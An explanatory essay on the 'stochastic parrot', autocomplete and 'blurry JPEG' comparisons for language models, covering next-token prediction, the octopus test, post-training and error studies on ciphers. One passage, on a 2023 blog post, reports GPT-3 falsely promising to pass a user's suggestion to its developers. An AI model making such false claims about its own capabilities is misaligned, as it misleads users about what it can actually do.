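# Stochastic parrots, autocomplete and blurry JPEGs: the sceptical comparisons for language models

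## What language models do and what the comparisons claim

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Since 2020, critics have used three comparisons to argue that language models are less than they seem.

The best-known comparison is the stochastic parrot. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued that a language model recombines pieces of its training text according to how often they go together, without any link to what the words mean. The comparison with autocomplete, the phone feature that suggests the next word of a message, was in use by 2020. In the Nautilus magazine essay *Welcome to the Next Level of Bullshit* (2020), the philosopher Raphaël Millière likened OpenAI's new model GPT-3 to a supercharged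 version of that feature, but immediately added that it could do far more than any phone. In February 2023, the science-fiction writer Chiang (2023) introduced the blurry JPEG in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, comparing the chatbot to an image file that is small because it has lost much of its detail.

Some critics also use the comparisons to argue that warnings about dangerous AI are hype. Judging these claims requires a rough understanding of how a language model works.

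### Predicting the next token

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words ("tokenizer" might become "token" and "izer"). The model assigns a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary, and the probabilities add up to 1. The lecture *N-gram Language Models* (Minneker, 2026) gives an example with whole words. After "The students opened their", an imaginary model gives "books" a probability of 0.35, "laptops" 0.22, "minds" 0.15 and "refrigerator" 0.0001.

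In training, the software compares such guesses with text that people have already written. The text itself contains the right answer at every position, and a number called the loss measures how far off the model was:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln P(\text{true next token} \mid \text{text so far})$$

If the students' sentence in fact goes on with "books", the loss is −ln 0.35, or about 1.05. If it goes on with "minds", the loss is 1.90, and with "refrigerator" 9.21. A model that had given the true token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. The software averages the loss over a batch of text, changes the model slightly so that the average falls, and does this again and again, over hundreds of billions of tokens for GPT-3 in 2020 and over trillions for the largest models since. This is next-token prediction. (With logarithms to base 2, the loss is also the number of bits that an ideal code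 would use to store the token, which is how compression comes into the debate.)

A trained model generates text by sampling, which means the software draws one token at random, using the model's probabilities as the odds. "Books" would come up in about 35 draws out of 100. The software then adds the token to the text, and the model predicts the next one from the longer text (Wollowski, 2024, *Large Language Models*). "Stochastic" refers to this kind of randomness. Developers can turn the randomness down until the software always takes the most probable token, so the disagreement is not really about the random draw.

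### A model made of counts

The simplest language model is a table. Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, builds one from three short sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". The probability that one word follows another is the number of times the pair occurs, divided by the number of times the first word occurs. "I" occurs three times, twice before "am" and once before "do", so the table gives "am" a probability of 2/3 after "I". Treating the start and the end of a sentence as if they were words gives the whole model:

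| Previous word | Next word and its probability |
|---|---|
| (start) | I 2/3, Sam 1/3 |
| I | am 2/3, do 1/3 |
| am | Sam 1/2, (end) 1/2 |
| Sam | I 1/2, (end) 1/2 |
| do, not, like, green, eggs, and | the word that follows in the third sentence, 1 |
| ham | (end) 1 |

We can generate a sentence by sampling from this table one word at a time. Suppose the first draw gives "Sam" (probability 1/3), the second "I" (1/2) and the third "do" (1/3). From "do" onwards, each word has only one possible successor, so the result is "Sam I do not like green eggs and ham", with a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/3, or 1 in 18. This sentence appears nowhere in the training text, though every pair of neighbouring words in it does. Even a table of counts can therefore produce a new sentence, and it does so in very nearly the way Bender and colleagues describe when they write of "haphazardly stitching together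 sequences of linguistic forms".

The table also fails on some good sentences. It gives "I like ham" a probability of zero, which makes the loss infinite, because "like" never comes straight after "I" in the three examples. Engineers avoid this by reserving a little probability for unseen pairs. They can also count longer runs of words. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) includes a sentence generated by a model that looks back two words and was trained on Jane Austen. It begins "'You are uniformly charming!' cried he, with a smile of associating". Each short stretch sounds like Austen, but the sentence as a whole makes no sense.

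Looking back over more words soon becomes impractical. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 2.5 billion possible pairs and about 3 × 10²³ possible runs of five, almost none of which anyone has ever written. According to Bender and colleagues, models of this type usually stopped at five words or fewer.

### What a neural network does differently

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, rather than a table of pairs. It turns each token into a list of numbers, passes these lists through layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 96 layers, and each token entered as a list of 12,288 numbers.

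Those lists, called vectors or embeddings, are one of the main differences between the network and a table of counts. The network learns them during training, and words that appear in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. Nautilus gives the standard illustration from word2vec, a much simpler system from 2013. If you subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and add the vector for "woman", the nearest word is "queen". Similar vectors let the network apply what it learns about one word to another. Counting "the dog barked" a thousand times doesn't help a table predict "the puppy barked", but a network with similar vectors for "dog" and "puppy" will give "barked" a reasonable probability after either, even if one of the two sentences never occurred in training. Transformers, the type of network that includes GPT-3, also use much more of the earlier text than five words,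 so a name on the first page can affect a prediction on the third.

The network still has the same training task as the table, however. For a program that uses only the previous word, the fractions in the table above minimise the average loss on the three sentences. Bender and colleagues emphasise this similarity. In their account, all these systems are trained to predict strings of words, and they differ in the size of their training data and in how much of the world they can affect. That is correct about the task, but it leaves open what a network with billions of parameters computes to do the task well. The table is no guide to that, because anyone can read everything it does in six lines.

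### From base model to agent

A model with only this training is called a base model. It continues text, which is often not what a user wants. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Post-training*, warn that there is a limit to what we can expect from a model trained only to predict the next word. Developers therefore add further stages of training, together called post-training.

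The first is usually instruction tuning, in which developers continue training the model on instructions paired with good responses. Only the text changes, not the loss function, so a critic can fairly call this more next-token prediction. OpenAI showed the effect in 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions.

Reinforcement learning is a larger change. The model writes a complete answer, the answer is given a score, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. In one version, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to predict which they will prefer and provides the scores. In another, the score comes from a check, such as whether a sum is right or a computer program passes its tests. Neither version compares the model's output with a true next token, so a high-scoring answer need not be one that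 anyone has written before.

Developers can also reward a model for solving checkable problems at length. A reasoning model is one trained by reinforcement learning to write out long workings, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025) are early examples. The workings help because every token the model writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one, so later steps can use the intermediate results. Users had already seen a milder form of this in models without this training when they put a few worked examples before the question.

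A language model's text can also cause actions when the model is connected to tools. An ordinary program checks the model's output for requests in an agreed format, such as to open a file or search the web, carries them out, and adds the results to the text before the model continues. A language model run in this loop is called an agent.

Through all these stages, the system still generates text one token at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. The claim that "it only predicts the next token" is therefore ambiguous. It correctly describes how even the latest agent produces text, but it is an incomplete description of what training rewards once reinforcement learning begins.

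Most of the comparisons were made before instruction tuning and training on human preferences were widely known. The language models that Bender and colleagues list range from BERT, with 340 million parameters, to Switch-C, with 1.6 trillion, and all of them are older than InstructGPT. Millière was writing about the original GPT-3. Chiang is a partial exception, because he was writing about ChatGPT, which had been through both kinds of training, but his evidence on arithmetic comes from GPT-3.

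### Arguing by analogy

Each comparison is an argument by analogy. It identifies a feature that a language model shares with something familiar, then infers that they share another. A parrot says human words because it has heard them, and a language model produces human sentences because of the sentences in its training text. The parrot doesn't know what the words mean, so the argument concludes that the model doesn't either. The argument from autocomplete is that a phone and GPT-3 both predict the next word, and nobody thinks the phone understands the message, so nobody should think GPT-3 does. Chiang compares a chatbot to a JPEG because both hold an approximation of something much bigger. Heavily compressed files contain errors introduced by the compression, and he infers that a chatbot's invented facts are errors of the same kind.

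The inference holds only if anything with the shared feature must also have the inferred one. Suppose that a phone's autocomplete cannot write a working computer program. If that is because it predicts next words, GPT-3 should be unable to write one too. But the reason may instead be that the phone keyboard runs a small model on a few words of context, in which case nothing follows about GPT-3. Nautilus lists writing code from a description among the things GPT-3 could do in 2020, so predicting next words does not rule it out. The inference about understanding is harder to settle, partly because people do not agree on what would count as understanding.

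A critic can also accept that a comparison identifies a real shared feature but say that it describes the feature slightly wrongly. *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), posted on the computer science blog Computational Complexity a week after Chiang's essay, agrees that a language model is a kind of compression but proposes orange juice concentrate as the better image. In its account, training removes the randomness in human writing, as a factory removes water from juice, and sampling puts some back. This changes the conclusion considerably, because reconstituted juice is a fresh version of the drink, whereas a blurry picture is a damaged copy. Chiang himself said that his analogy would no longer hold if models started to produce text as good as the text they learned from.

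### Four things a comparison may describe

People who argue over these comparisons are often talking about different things. A comparison may describe any of the following:

- The training task, meaning what the training rewarded. Developers know this, and for many models they have published it.
- The output, meaning what the text is like: whether it copies its sources, whether it is true, whether it hangs together over several pages. Anyone with the text can examine this, although to check for copying one also needs the training data.
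- The internal mechanism, meaning the calculation that turns the text so far into probabilities. To learn about this, researchers have to look inside the network.
- The limits of ability, meaning what the system cannot do, or what no system of its kind ever could. Tests can show that a particular model fails at something. A claim about every future model needs an argument as well.

A statement can be right about one of these and wrong about another. "It predicts the next word" correctly describes the training task of a base model, but it reveals little about the mechanism, because the word-pair table and GPT-3 share that task and have almost nothing else in common.

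Writers move between the four without saying so. Dale (2020), in *GPT-3*, an early assessment for people in the language-technology business, first observes that the model often gave correct answers and often gave false ones, which is a claim about output. He explains this by saying that only a "fortuitous alignment of its textual statistics" inclines GPT-3 towards the truth, which is a claim about mechanism. He concludes that GPT-3 is a poor fit for any use where truth matters, which is a claim about limits. This conclusion was sound advice in 2020, and it would have been just as sound if his account of the mechanism were wrong, because anyone could see the false answers. It does not follow that a later model with different training must have the same fault.

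The parrot comparison is the hardest of the three to classify. "Stitching together" describes a mechanism, but "without any reference to meaning" could describe either the mechanism or the training data. Readers commonly take the whole phrase to mean that there are things language models will never be able to do.

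## Stochastic parrots: form without meaning

The argument behind the parrot comparison was published in 2020, a year before the phrase, in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, claimed in it that a system which learns only from text cannot learn what the text means, however much of it there is. The paper grew out of a long argument on Twitter in 2018 and, as the essay *To Dissect an Octopus* recounts, won the prize for best thematic paper at the 2020 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

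### Meaning as a link to something outside language

Bender and Koller start from two definitions. Form is whatever one can observe of language: marks on a page, the bytes of a file, the movements of a speaker's mouth. Meaning is a relation between forms and something that is not language, which they write as

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, meaning what people use expressions to convey, and M contains the pairs of expression and intent that belong together. For instance, "Open the window!" is paired with a speaker's wish that somebody open a particular window. On this definition, understanding an expression means getting from the expression to the intent.

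A dictionary gives only the conventional meaning of a word, the part that stays the same whoever uses it. The listener has to add what she knows about the speaker and the situation. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon" for the camera, the conventional meaning identifies only the emperor, and the listener has to work out that the photographer wants a hand tucked inside the coat.

A language model's training text contains many expressions from E but no intents from I. It is an open question whether a clever enough learner could reconstruct the intents from patterns in the expressions, and Bender and Koller try to answer it with a thought experiment.

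### The octopus test

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate desert islands and send each other messages by telegraph through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English and has never seen the islands, but he is very good at statistics. After listening long enough, he can predict how B will answer A, and he has noticed that certain words appear in similar contexts. One day he cuts the cable and starts answering A himself.

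At first O succeeds, because A and B mostly exchanged small talk and O can produce new sentences of the kind B used to send. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one, and asks how B got on with it. O doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but B often replied "Cool idea, great job!" when A talked about ropes and nails, so O sends that. A may well be satisfied, though according to Bender and Koller this is only because she does all the work of making sense of the reply. Finally a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. O has no useful answer, and A would discover the deception if she survived long enough to notice it.

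Bender and Koller give two further cases that isolate the question of meaning. In the first, a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, but never shown what any program does when it runs, is asked to execute a program. In the second, a model trained on English text and unconnected photographs is asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller call these tests "ridiculous" and say that this is their point, since the training data lacks the information the tests require. They add that children don't learn language from form alone either. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German from it.

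If O cannot work out the intents from the messages, he lacks the relation M. Bender and Koller also predict that his replies will expose him, but that does not follow from their definitions. It requires a further assumption, which they state when they consider whether a huge amount of text might be enough, arguing that people always have new things to say, so without meaning "O would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". This overlooks the possibility that O learns a rule. Someone who has never counted objects can still follow one page of instructions for adding columns of digits and answer infinitely many sums.

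### "Three plus five equals"

Bender and Koller tested their prediction on GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. They wrote an opening in which a man called Robinson, chased by a bear, asks a survivalist what to do with his sticks. GPT-2 produced five continuations, none of which would have helped him. In one, the survivalist tells Robinson to take a stick, punch the bear and run to the store. In another, he tells Robinson to hold the sticks over his head.

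They also had GPT-2 complete the words "Three plus five equals" five times. Four of the continuations answered seven, six, ten and five, and the other gave no answer. They concluded that the sum was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict strings.

GPT-3 was such a system. OpenAI published its results in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* in May 2020, a few weeks before Bender and Koller presented their paper. OpenAI reported that GPT-3, when given worked examples, got every sum right in a test of adding two numbers below 100. It was right about 80 per cent of the time with three-digit numbers, but only about 10 per cent of the time with five-digit numbers. OpenAI's researchers searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so recall of those exact sums explains very little of the three-digit score.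 Researchers have since traced how some models carry out addition internally.

So the claim about "any pure LM" was wrong, but the effect on the wider argument is less clear. One could conclude that GPT-3 had learned something about the meaning of number words from form alone, or that addition does not need meaning. Bender and Koller had considered the similar case of programs that learn to translate without ever seeing a text paired with its translation. They write that if these became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding.

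That reply is consistent, but whatever a model manages to do, we can say afterwards that the task did not require meaning. We then can't use the thesis to predict which tasks a model will fail, although the octopus story seemed to allow such predictions.

### The 2021 paper and the dispute at Google

Many people first heard of the stochastic parrots paper through a row over its publication. Google asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees, saying that it ignored relevant research. She set conditions, and in December 2020 Google announced that it had accepted her resignation. She said that it had fired her. In February 2021 Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, for what it called breaches of its code of conduct and security rules. Mitchell appears on the published paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell",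 affiliated with "The Aether". Bender's list of press coverage, *Stochastic Parrots*, begins with articles from December 2020, three months before the paper appeared at a conference.

The paper is about the risks of ever larger language models. Bender and colleagues start with the energy and money used in training, and note that the people who suffer most from climate change are the least likely to benefit from the models. They then discuss the training data. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men. The makers of another large collection removed every page containing one of about 400 "bad" words, most of them about sex, which also reduced the influence of websites built by and for gay and transgender people. A model trained on such text will repeat its prejudices, which are hard to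 check for when developers gather more text than anyone can document. Bender and colleagues also warn that extremists could fill message boards with generated posts, and that users could extract personal details from a model.

Very little of this depends on whether language models are parrots. A model that understood every word could still have learned the prejudices in its training text, and it would use just as much electricity. The parrot claim matters most for the risk that researchers will mistake high scores on language tests for progress towards understanding and neglect other approaches.

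### The definition, and coherence in the eye of the beholder

The famous sentence describes a language model as "haphazardly" stitching together sequences of linguistic forms from its training data, "according to probabilistic information about how they combine" but without reference to meaning. "Haphazardly" is in tension with the second phrase, because choosing words by well-estimated probabilities is not haphazard in the ordinary sense. The sentence also doesn't specify how long the "sequences" are. The description fits nearly every writer if they are only a word or two long, but if they are long passages, it implies that models copy, which would have to be checked by measurement.

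Bender and colleagues make a stronger claim a little earlier in the paper. They write that text from a language model is not grounded in "communicative intent", in any model of the world, or in any model of the reader's state of mind. They say it "can't have been", because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and the machine cannot do so.

Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, goes through this passage line by line. He is sympathetic to the paper and accepts that models have no intent of their own. He thinks a language model may have a model of "its own" world, a closed system of text, but not of ours. Connecting it to a live train timetable would change little, in his view, because the model would receive the timetable as more text. He finds the remark about the reader's state of mind the hardest to accept, because an industry now adjusts models to suit an imagined reader,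 partly by having people rate the answers.

Salvaggio also notices that much of the training data does consist of people sharing thoughts with listeners. He answers that the text preserves the form of the sharing but not the intent. That may be true, but it isn't enough to support the passage. "It can't have been" is an inference from a model's training data to what is going on inside it. Whether a network has built up some model of the world to predict text is a question about its mechanism, and nobody can settle it by listing what was missing from the data.

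Bender and colleagues argue that a model's text can make sense even though the model means nothing by it, because coherence is "in the eye of the beholder". When people talk, each keeps track of what the other knows and wants. Readers do the same with writers they never meet, forming a partial picture of who wrote the words and why, and they bring this habit to text from a machine. The paper's example is a series of answers by GPT-3 about the Wagner group, the Russian mercenary company, including a long and fluent biography of its leader. A reader may think an informed person wrote the text, although no such person did.

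This is a convincing account of how people read, and it explains why fluent text is such poor evidence of a mind. It is less convincing as an account of everything models produce. When a model writes a program that runs correctly or gets a sum right, the reader has not supplied the correctness. Bender and colleagues could reply that a working program still conveys nobody's intent, and on their definition that may be true. But then their point about coherence leaves out much of what people use models for.

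### Where the phrase came from and how it spread

In May 2026, five years after the paper, Bender (2026) looked back at the phrase's history in a set of "frequently unasked questions" titled *Stochastic Parrots*. Others have used similar phrases, including the philosopher Regina Rini ("statistical parrot") and the computer scientist Stuart Russell ("randomized parrots"). Bender followed the phrase on social media, at first out of professional interest, because linguists rarely get to see a new expression develop from the beginning.

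The phrase spread well beyond its source, a paper on the risks of large models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, applied it to himself and added "so r u", and the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development cited the paper. The metaphor also entered discussions of teaching, and *Unsafe AI for Education* (2025), an interview with Bender, examines its influence there.

### How Bender and Mitchell restate it in 2026

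Bender now insists that "stochastic parrot" is a description, not a hypothesis that an experiment could test. She also points out, correctly, that the word "stochastic" already allows for new combinations. A table of word pairs built from three sentences can produce a fourth, so showing that a model has written something new refutes only the cruder idea that a parrot repeats whole phrases, not the 2021 definition.

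Margaret Mitchell makes a similar point in a 2026 post. She writes that language models draw on what they have learned to "parrot smaller spans of text" that are likely continuations, and are not designed to repeat their training text word for word. She applies the phrase "stochastic parrots" only to language models, not to the "AI" systems that contain them, which may include a search engine, a calculator or other software. She defends the phrase as a protection against the common mistake of assuming that human-like output comes from a human-like process.

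Bender objects to the term "AI" itself. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she writes that it does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, which would leave little to say about "AI" in general, including whether it is a parrot. Salvaggio makes a distinction similar to Mitchell's. In *on flocks*, another post on his website, Cybernetic Forests, he says he is "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" when he describes systems of agents, which he prefers to call "stochastic flocks".

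The restriction to language models lets Mitchell set aside objections about tools, which sit outside the model. It does not answer the objection in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) that the phrase described models that had learned only to predict text, and that today's models are very different. Post-training changes the parameters of the network itself, so a modern chatbot does not contain an unchanged text predictor to which the old description still applies.

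In 2020, Bender and Koller defined a language model as a system trained only on string prediction, and said that their argument does not cover systems trained on certain other tasks. Reading-comprehension exercises, for example, include information about how one piece of text bears on another, and a model might learn "some aspects of meaning" from them. They also conceded that a learner could conceivably learn what Java programs mean from code on GitHub, because some of it consists of tests that state what a program should return for a given input. The learner would have to be equipped to recognise and interpret those tests. Developers now supply this kind of information directly in training, by running the programs that models write and rewarding those that pass.

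### Seven claims under one name

The term "stochastic parrot" has come to stand for several different claims. The essay *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* distinguishes seven and rates how well each has held up.

| Name in the essay | What the claim asserts | Is it empirical? | The essay's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian | The model works like a table of which words follow which | Yes | Refuted; true of older models |
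| Unreasoning | The answers may be right, but the process behind them is not reasoning | Yes, if the critic specifies the process | Arguably true of GPT-3, hard to defend now |
| Optimisation artefact | The apparent skill is a surface pattern and will collapse on unfamiliar problems | Yes | Weakening as models improve |
| Frozen knowledge | The model cannot revise its beliefs, because its parameters stay fixed after training | Yes, unless the critic rules out revision within a conversation by definition | Fails now; at most an engineering limit |
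| Social normative | Reasoning requires being answerable to other people for what one says | No | Valid for those who accept the definition |
| Teleological | Reasoning requires goals, and the model has none of its own | Partly; it depends on what counts as a goal | Refuted where it is empirical |
| Spiritual | The model lacks consciousness, a soul or some other non-computational ingredient | No | Mostly beyond refutation |

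The essay interprets the 2021 paper as combining the unreasoning, optimisation-artefact and social-normative claims. It also notes that the ambiguity is useful to critics, because people with very different objections can all agree that models are "just stochastic parrots", and someone who loses the argument about one claim can move to another without saying so.

The Markovian claim is true of transformers in the mathematical sense, because any program that computes its next-token probabilities from a window of fixed length is a Markov chain. But a transformer doesn't work by looking up how often one string followed another, and Bender and colleagues don't say that it does. They contrast the older models, which looked back about five words, with transformers, whose text seems coherent over whole paragraphs.

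The list also has no separate entry for Bender and Koller's central claim, that a model's words have no link to anything outside language. Philosophers have given most of their attention to this claim.

### Do a model's words refer to anything?

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), reject the definition of meaning that the octopus argument starts from. They think much of a word's meaning lies in its role among other concepts. Seven, for example, comes after six and before eight and is the sum of three and four, and a person who has mastered all such connections doesn't seem to be missing anything. If meaning consists of roles like this, researchers can tell whether a model has it only by examining how its internal states relate to one another, not from its training data or training task.

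Bender and Koller had anticipated this objection, arguing that a structure of relations among expressions is only a deeper kind of syntax, and that calling it meaning ignores the fact that people use language to convey intents. The catapult example also shows what roles leave out, since O might know everything people have written about coconuts and still not recognise one if he saw it. This reply has more force for "coconut" than for "seven", which may be why arithmetic was an unlucky choice of example.

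Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen discuss the coconut example in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). They draw on a philosophical tradition which holds that what a word refers to depends on more than what is in the speaker's head. Hilary Putnam, one of its founders, admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because he got it from a community of speakers whose use of the word goes back to the trees. The text that a model learns from has a similar history, so O's "coconut" may refer to coconuts even though he couldn't pick one out. Mandelkern and Linzen claim only that this history may be enough. Much depends on whether a model counts as a member of the community or as a device that emits its words.

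Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, the philosopher who compared GPT-3 to autocomplete, make a different case in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They distinguish five things people call "grounding" and argue that only one matters here, the link between an internal state and the thing it represents. To have this link, the state must carry information about the thing, and a selection process must have favoured it for doing so. Training on human ratings can provide this selection if raters prefer answers that are true of the world. In their account, a model doesn't need a camera or a body for this, and neither would be enough.

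Bender and Koller concede that a system could conceivably learn meaning from photographs linked to text, to the extent that the data represents what people intended. In their example with the dogs, they specified that there was no such link. Captions provide one, and many current chatbots have learned from images as well as text. A critic extending the 2020 argument to these chatbots would have to show that captions still leave out too much of what people intended.

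The people who give these replies can agree on what the octopus heard and what he can send down the cable, and still disagree about which relation should be called meaning.

### From a description to a limit

At the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* debate, Bender defended the position that language models "do not really understand". If she is right, and no result could refute the description "stochastic parrot", it is hard to see how the phrase can support any conclusion about what models will be unable to do. Most people would accept that a pocket calculator manipulates digits without understanding numbers, but nobody concludes from this that it will get a long division wrong.

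Even if a system has no access to meaning, it follows that it cannot do a task only if the task requires such access. That premise can be tested, and it is false if a system without access to meaning does the task, as happened with addition. A critic can still argue that some other task is different, but that argument rests on evidence about the task, and the comparison to a parrot does not strengthen it.

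The 2021 paper treated whether language models understand as a testable question. Bender and colleagues wrote that no actual understanding was taking place, "as can be shown by careful manipulation of the test data". One of the experiments they relied on concerned Google's model BERT, which had scored surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments. Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao found in 2019 that certain words in the test predicted the right answers. When they added negated versions of the questions, so that those words no longer helped, BERT's score fell to chance. This was good evidence that BERT had not understood the arguments. But if failing the altered test is evidence against understanding, a later model's success on such a test must be some evidence for it. On Bender's present position, neither kind of result counts as evidence.

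The description does support a conclusion about readers. Fluent writing used to be a fairly reliable sign that a person meant it and could answer for it, but text from a language model carries no such guarantee, however capable the model is. The risk of being misled may even grow as the writing improves, because errors become harder to notice. Bender and colleagues give an example from machine translation, in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated "good morning" in his Arabic post as "attack them" in Hebrew.

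## Autocomplete: the argument from next-word prediction

People who compare language models to autocomplete start from the fact, which nobody disputes, that the models are trained to predict the next word, and they don't need a theory of meaning. In the best version of the argument, they use this training task to predict which mistakes a model will make.

### From "supercharged" to "spicy"

The comparison to autocomplete has no single author. In October 2019 John Seabrook wrote about predictive text in a New Yorker article that let readers see how GPT-2 would have continued it at various points. Millière wrote of "supercharged" autocomplete in 2020. People also say "glorified autocomplete" and "autocomplete on steroids", though it is unclear who first used either.

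Some writers used "autocomplete" only to explain how language models work. *Doctor GPT-3*, an introduction for general readers, suggests thinking of the model as "an amazing autocomplete function" and describes the many kinds of task it can do. By 2023 writers were also using the word dismissively. The short blog post *GPT3 is Just Spicy Autocomplete* (2023) opens with a disclaimer that its author lacks the time or energy to convince anyone, then reproduces a conversation with GPT-3. The model writes that it is not "a fancy version of auto-complete" and that it will pass a suggestion about hiring journalists on to its developers, which it had no means of doing. The post leaves readers to notice that this false promise is also a likely thing for a helpful assistant to write. Mealey's *Autocomplete is enough of a miracle* tries instead to restore some wonder to "autocomplete" while removing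 it from "artificial intelligence".

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that larger models were not becoming reliable or truthful, because they had no model of the world and were "just trying to autocomplete our sentences". This needs much more support than an argument from the training task alone, because it is a claim about how the models work and so requires evidence from inside the network.

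### What a phone keyboard does

A phone keyboard takes the last few words of a message and displays the words it rates most likely to come next, usually three. In 2018 Andrew Hard and colleagues at Google described a neural network that does this with about 1.4 million parameters and a vocabulary of 10,000 words. GPT-3 has 125,000 times as many parameters, but both are language models. Someone who keeps tapping the middle suggestion generates text much as ChatGPT does, one likely word after another.

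Apart from size, autocomplete and a chatbot differ in what the user already knows. Someone typing a message knows what she wants to say and ignores any suggestion that doesn't fit. If she types "The meeting is on", then "Monday" is a good suggestion even when the meeting is on Thursday, because she will correct it. Someone who asks a chatbot when the meeting is can't correct a wrong answer, because he doesn't know the day. The worry behind the comparison is that a system trained to find likely words will produce them whenever it has no reliable answer, even if they are wrong.

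### Predicting errors from the training task

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) turned this worry into a set of predictions. Autoregression means predicting each word from the ones before it. They borrowed their method from cognitive science, where researchers try to understand an intelligent system through the problems it developed to solve. For example, Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year and has to find them again, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, which depends less on buried food. Language models developed to solve a different problem, predicting the next word of internet text.

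Suppose a user asks a model to decode a message in rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. The model should produce the output that is most probable given the input. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well the coded message fits a proposed decoding. The second is how probable the decoded text is in general. For a cipher, the first factor alone should determine the answer, because only one decoding fits. But a network's estimates are rarely exact, so some wrong decodings also get a little probability, and how common they are then affects the answer.

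In one of the tests the correct decoding said that some people's names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed". In rot-13 the two words differ by one letter, "punagrq" and "punatrq". Suppose a model rates the coded word as 90 times more likely to have come from "chanted", but rates "changed" as 1,000 times more likely to occur in that sentence. Multiplying the two factors favours "changed" by about 11 to 1. If the model decoded the cipher exactly, the first factor for "changed" would be zero, and it would not matter how likely the word was in the sentence. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a network's errors should look as if it multiplied these numbers, not that it really does so.

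They made three predictions. Models should be less accurate when the correct answer is improbable text. Models should also be less accurate on rare tasks, because their estimates are rougher when they have seen few examples. Improbable inputs should lower accuracy too, but by less, because networks often cope well with unfamiliar inputs.

### Ciphers, acronyms and counting

The 2023 tests covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of which have a simple procedure that always works. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*. To vary the probability of the answer, they took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and then shuffled the result. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet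 climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

GPT-4 decoded rot-13 correctly 51 per cent of the time when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13 per cent of the time when it was a shuffled one. Shuffled answers also lowered its accuracy from 97 to 53 per cent at reversing a list of words, and from 83 to 2 per cent at swapping every "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it.

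For the prediction about rare tasks, McCoy and colleagues paired common tasks with uncommon ones of about the same difficulty. GPT-4's results include these:

| Common task | Accuracy | Rare task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher with a shift of 3 | 76% | Decode a cipher with a shift of 2 | 2% |
| Join the first letters of some words | 76% | Join their second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
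| Put words in alphabetical order | 80% | Put words in reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | 39% | Translate into "Boar Etruscan" | 13% |

The common calculation converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so worked examples of it are all over the web. The researchers invented Boar Etruscan, which works like Pig Latin but adds "-uv" to words instead of "-ay".

In the most telling result, on ciphers, GPT-4 scored at least 50 per cent with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, and below 3 per cent with each of the other 22. Those three shifts appear most often online, because 1 is the obvious textbook example, Julius Caesar used 3, and people on web forums use 13 to hide spoilers. People also misread unlikely words as likely ones, which is why proofreading is hard, but anyone who can count back three letters can also count back two. GPT-4 was therefore not applying a general rule for shifting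 letters. Where it did worst, it often produced famous quotations. Given a coded sentence about a doctor of humanities who founded a newspaper, it answered with "To be or not to be". That fits the Bayesian account, because a model that can get almost no information from the code has only the general probability of the text to go on.

GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in ascending order (82 per cent) and descending order (80 per cent), both of which are common in text. This suggests that its difficulty with reverse alphabetical order was not simply due to reverse sorting being harder.

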